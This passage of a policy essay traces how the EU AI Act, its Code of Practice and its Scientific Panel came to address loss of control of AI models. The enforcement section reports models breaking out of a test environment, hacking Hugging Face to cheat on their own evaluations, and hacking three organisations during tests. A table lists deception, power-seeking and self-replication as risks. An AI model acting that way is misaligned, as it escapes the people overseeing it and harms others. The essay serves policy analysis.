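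OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the ministers met. The release came too late to affect their text, but it changed the negotiations that followed. Lawmakers could now try a system with no fixed purpose for themselves. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful models for six months, and Jaan Tallinn signed it.

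Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, criticised that letter for focusing on distant dangers. Two weeks later she and more than 50 other researchers and organisations urged the EU to regulate general-purpose AI because of the harm it was already causing. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas had recommended this kind of agreement in 2021.

Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, with duties for the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which companies build products like ChatGPT. On 13 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used her annual State of the Union speech to repeat a warning, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives in May, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The speech did not change the law, but it showed that a Commission president could now mention extinction without embarrassment.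 In 2017, by contrast, Parliament's legal affairs committee had removed a much vaguer remark about the survival of the species from Delvaux's draft.

France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in November and proposed codes of conduct without immediate penalties. France and Germany each had a promising start-up to protect. The compromise reached in December placed light duties on most general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most capable.

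### Systemic risk in the Act and loss of control in the Code

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely, and can seriously affect health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act does not use the word "extinction", and its definition covers much more than existential risk. For example, the risk of a model leading thousands of employers to discriminate could qualify.

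The law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). That would take about 12 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its size and number of users. Haydn Belfield and his Cambridge colleagues had asked in 2020 for records of computing power. The Act goes further by using computing power to trigger legal duties, though this does not prove that lawmakers got the idea from Cambridge.

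Providers of these models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. In a recital, lawmakers mention models that copy themselves or train other models, and control problems related to "alignment with human intent". The expert group had removed its own reference to alignment in 2019.

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It sets out how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must comply in another way. The chapter on safety and security names four risks that providers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

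| | Longer-term passage and its footnote, April 2019 | Code of Practice, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the concern? | AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence, transformative AI | People losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model |
| How might it arise? | No explanation | Misalignment, deception, power-seeking, resistance to changed goals, self-replication, self-improvement |
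| Is it realistic? | "Many others" think not | No verdict; providers must assess it |
| Who should act? | Nobody in particular | The provider of the model |
| What should they do? | "Regular assessments" | Assess the risk, decide in advance how much is acceptable, and not proceed if it is higher |

The drafters described what could go wrong rather than a type of AI. A company can test whether a model deceives its evaluators without deciding whether the model is an AGI, so the definitions that divided the expert group matter much less.

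Metzinger's main concern, machine suffering, is not one of the four risks. The Code mentions "non-human welfare" in a longer list of matters to consider, which could cover machine suffering, but the drafters were probably thinking of animals.

The Code shares one of the weaknesses of the group's assessment list, because each company decides how much risk it will accept. Unlike the list, the Code requires the company to send its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the AI Office can disagree.

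### The Scientific Panel

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 experts to help the AI Office supervise these models. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, used to run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced*, he now works at the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as does José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the 2020 response with Belfield.

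The European Commission's list of members includes several other people from the earlier debates. Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University and Raja Chatila served on the 2018 expert group, which Stix coordinated. Miles Brundage spoke at Parliament's 2017 workshop, and Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald chaired working groups that drafted the Code. Tallinn and Metzinger are not on the list.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) lists loss of control, deceptive behaviour, self-replication and recursive self-improvement among the areas of expertise sought, none of which were named in the 2018 announcement.

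| | Expert group, 2018 | Scientific Panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 52 members | 60 members |
| People employed by AI companies | Allowed; about half the members came from industry | Excluded, along with anyone under contract to a provider |
| Industry's place | In the group | In a separate Advisory Forum |
| Decisions | Consensus, with a vote as a last resort | Simple majority for a formal alert; one third of members for an information request |
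| Effect | Advice that the Commission could ignore | Advice, and alerts that allow the Commission to use its powers |

Candidates for the panel had to declare jobs, research funding and advisory posts from the previous five years, and the Commission publishes the members' declarations. These rules respond to much of the criticism of the expert group. Companies can no longer threaten to walk out of the body that writes the scientific advice, but they can still give their views through the Advisory Forum. The forum has 174 members from companies, universities and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026).

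The voting rules may matter as much. It takes 31 of the panel's 60 members to formally warn the AI Office about a model, and 20 to ask the Office to demand information from a company. The Office may refuse, but a minority that takes a danger seriously can make that request without persuading the sceptics.

Experts who are independent of AI companies can still have other interests. Nicolas Moës, the vice-chair, has led The Future Society, a think tank that campaigned for rules on general-purpose models. It has also joined an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce those rules fully (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Few experts work on loss of control, and many of them have worked for organisations with a position on the subject.

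### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff.

The first incidents came a few days before enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests.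 The expert group's 2020 assessment list had asked some developers to consider this kind of behaviour.

Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission began by collecting information, and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

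On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement. Its members then contributed to further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the two companies had to describe every case in which a model broke containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since. Unlike the "regular assessments" that the expert group had recommended, this inquiry had someone in charge and required the companies to account for past events.

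By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission may not have the legal power to punish either company for these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers therefore argue the Act does not cover them. Stanciuc describes the opposing argument, that the escapes could reveal a failure to assess risks during internal research.

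The exemption makes sense for a narrow system, because a prototype that misdiagnoses skin cancer cannot hurt a patient until a doctor uses it. But a model that can break out of its test environment can do damage before anyone sells it. If the lawyers are right, a laboratory could develop a dangerous model for years under the exemption. The data-centre system would also stay outside the rules on general-purpose models if its owner built it from scratch and never put it on the market.

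The open letter that Uuk summarises describes another weakness, which is that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to check claims about computing power and test results. A company that reported 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations when it had used twice as many would avoid the presumption of systemic risk unless somebody verified the figure.

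### Possible explanations

The technology, what the rules applied to, the lobbying, and the people involved had all changed since 2019, and this time the result was binding law. The order in which these changes happened helps to separate them.

The Scientific Panel did not shape the Act or the Code, because the Commission appointed it after both were finished. Its membership is more likely a result of the change, since the Commission needed people who had studied loss of control once the law required someone to assess it. The people who drafted the Code probably had more influence. Bengio had publicly warned of extinction before he helped to draft it, and a different group might have worded it differently. But he and his colleagues were adding detail to a category that politicians had already created.

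The Future of Life Institute asked for rules on general-purpose systems in August 2021, and the first draft article on them appeared three months later. The lobbying may have influenced the text, although member states could have noticed the lack of such rules themselves. Existential-risk organisations had also lobbied in 2020, in response to the White Paper, but the 2021 proposal contained little of their distinctive advice. The later campaign made a narrower request and attracted allies who did not share the campaigners' fears. It helps to explain why the Act covers general-purpose models, but not why it treats loss of control as a risk, since the 2021 and 2022 texts dealt with ordinary high-risk uses.

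Advances in the technology match the timing of that second step better. Lawmakers added the special rules for the most capable models only after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared. The sceptics' main objection in 2019 had been that AGI was unrealistic, and each new model made this harder to maintain. *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), described capabilities "unimaginable only a few months or even weeks ago". Public alarm grew along with the technology, so it is hard to tell how much lawmakers were reacting to the models and how much to the warnings about them.

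The move from regulating uses to regulating models removed an obstacle to including catastrophic risk in EU law. The Act makes the provider of a model responsible for dangers that come from its general abilities. None of the practitioners the expert group wrote for clearly had that responsibility. But something else led to the move, so it cannot be the original cause of the law's attention to catastrophic risk.

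Catastrophic risk entered binding law even though agreement should have been harder there, because companies have more reason to fight a rule that carries a fine. So it was probably not left out of the Guidelines because they were voluntary. The EU's voting rules may have helped. Parliament decides by majority, and blocking a law in the Council takes at least four countries with over 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had about 47% of the population in 2023 but still needed a fourth country, whereas a minority in the expert group did not need to find allies in this way.

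The legislative process also let politicians agree on the general idea of systemic risk and leave the details to a code, an enforcement office and later a scientific panel. The expert group's agreement on assessments was equally general, but no similar code or body followed to work out the details.

### Critics who think the balance has shifted too far

Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch name the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy as influential organisations in AI policy, and argue that longtermist ideas receive outsized resources. They also consider extinction a convenient subject for companies, because profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it does not. In their view, companies can meanwhile appear responsible by funding safety research.

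This plausibly described a debate about the distant future, but it fits the Act less well. The Act's rules on loss of control could cost OpenAI or Anthropic 3% of its turnover within the next few years, which is a risk to any business model. Companies may still prefer those rules to stricter liability for discrimination.

In March 2025, while the experts were still drafting it, several of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested that the Code would require providers to assess loss of control but let them treat risks to fundamental rights and democracy as optional. The final version requires providers to consider such risks, but does not include them among the four that every provider must assess. The critics have a good case, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights. One defence of the Code is that most discrimination occurs when somebody uses a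 model in a decision about a person, and the high-risk rules cover that.

Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk requirements, which descend from the Guidelines, to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The expert group had put these requirements at the centre of its work and AGI in a footnote. Yet as of December 2026, the Commission can already fine a company that neglects the risk of loss of control, while an employer's biased hiring software does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

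The delay does not show that concern about catastrophe caused the neglect of present harms. Companies had lobbied for more time, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Some rules on present harms already apply, including the ban on social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The critics would have a stronger case if the AI Office had moved staff from work on discrimination to work on loss of control, or if lawmakers had given up rules on present harms to get rules on catastrophic risk.
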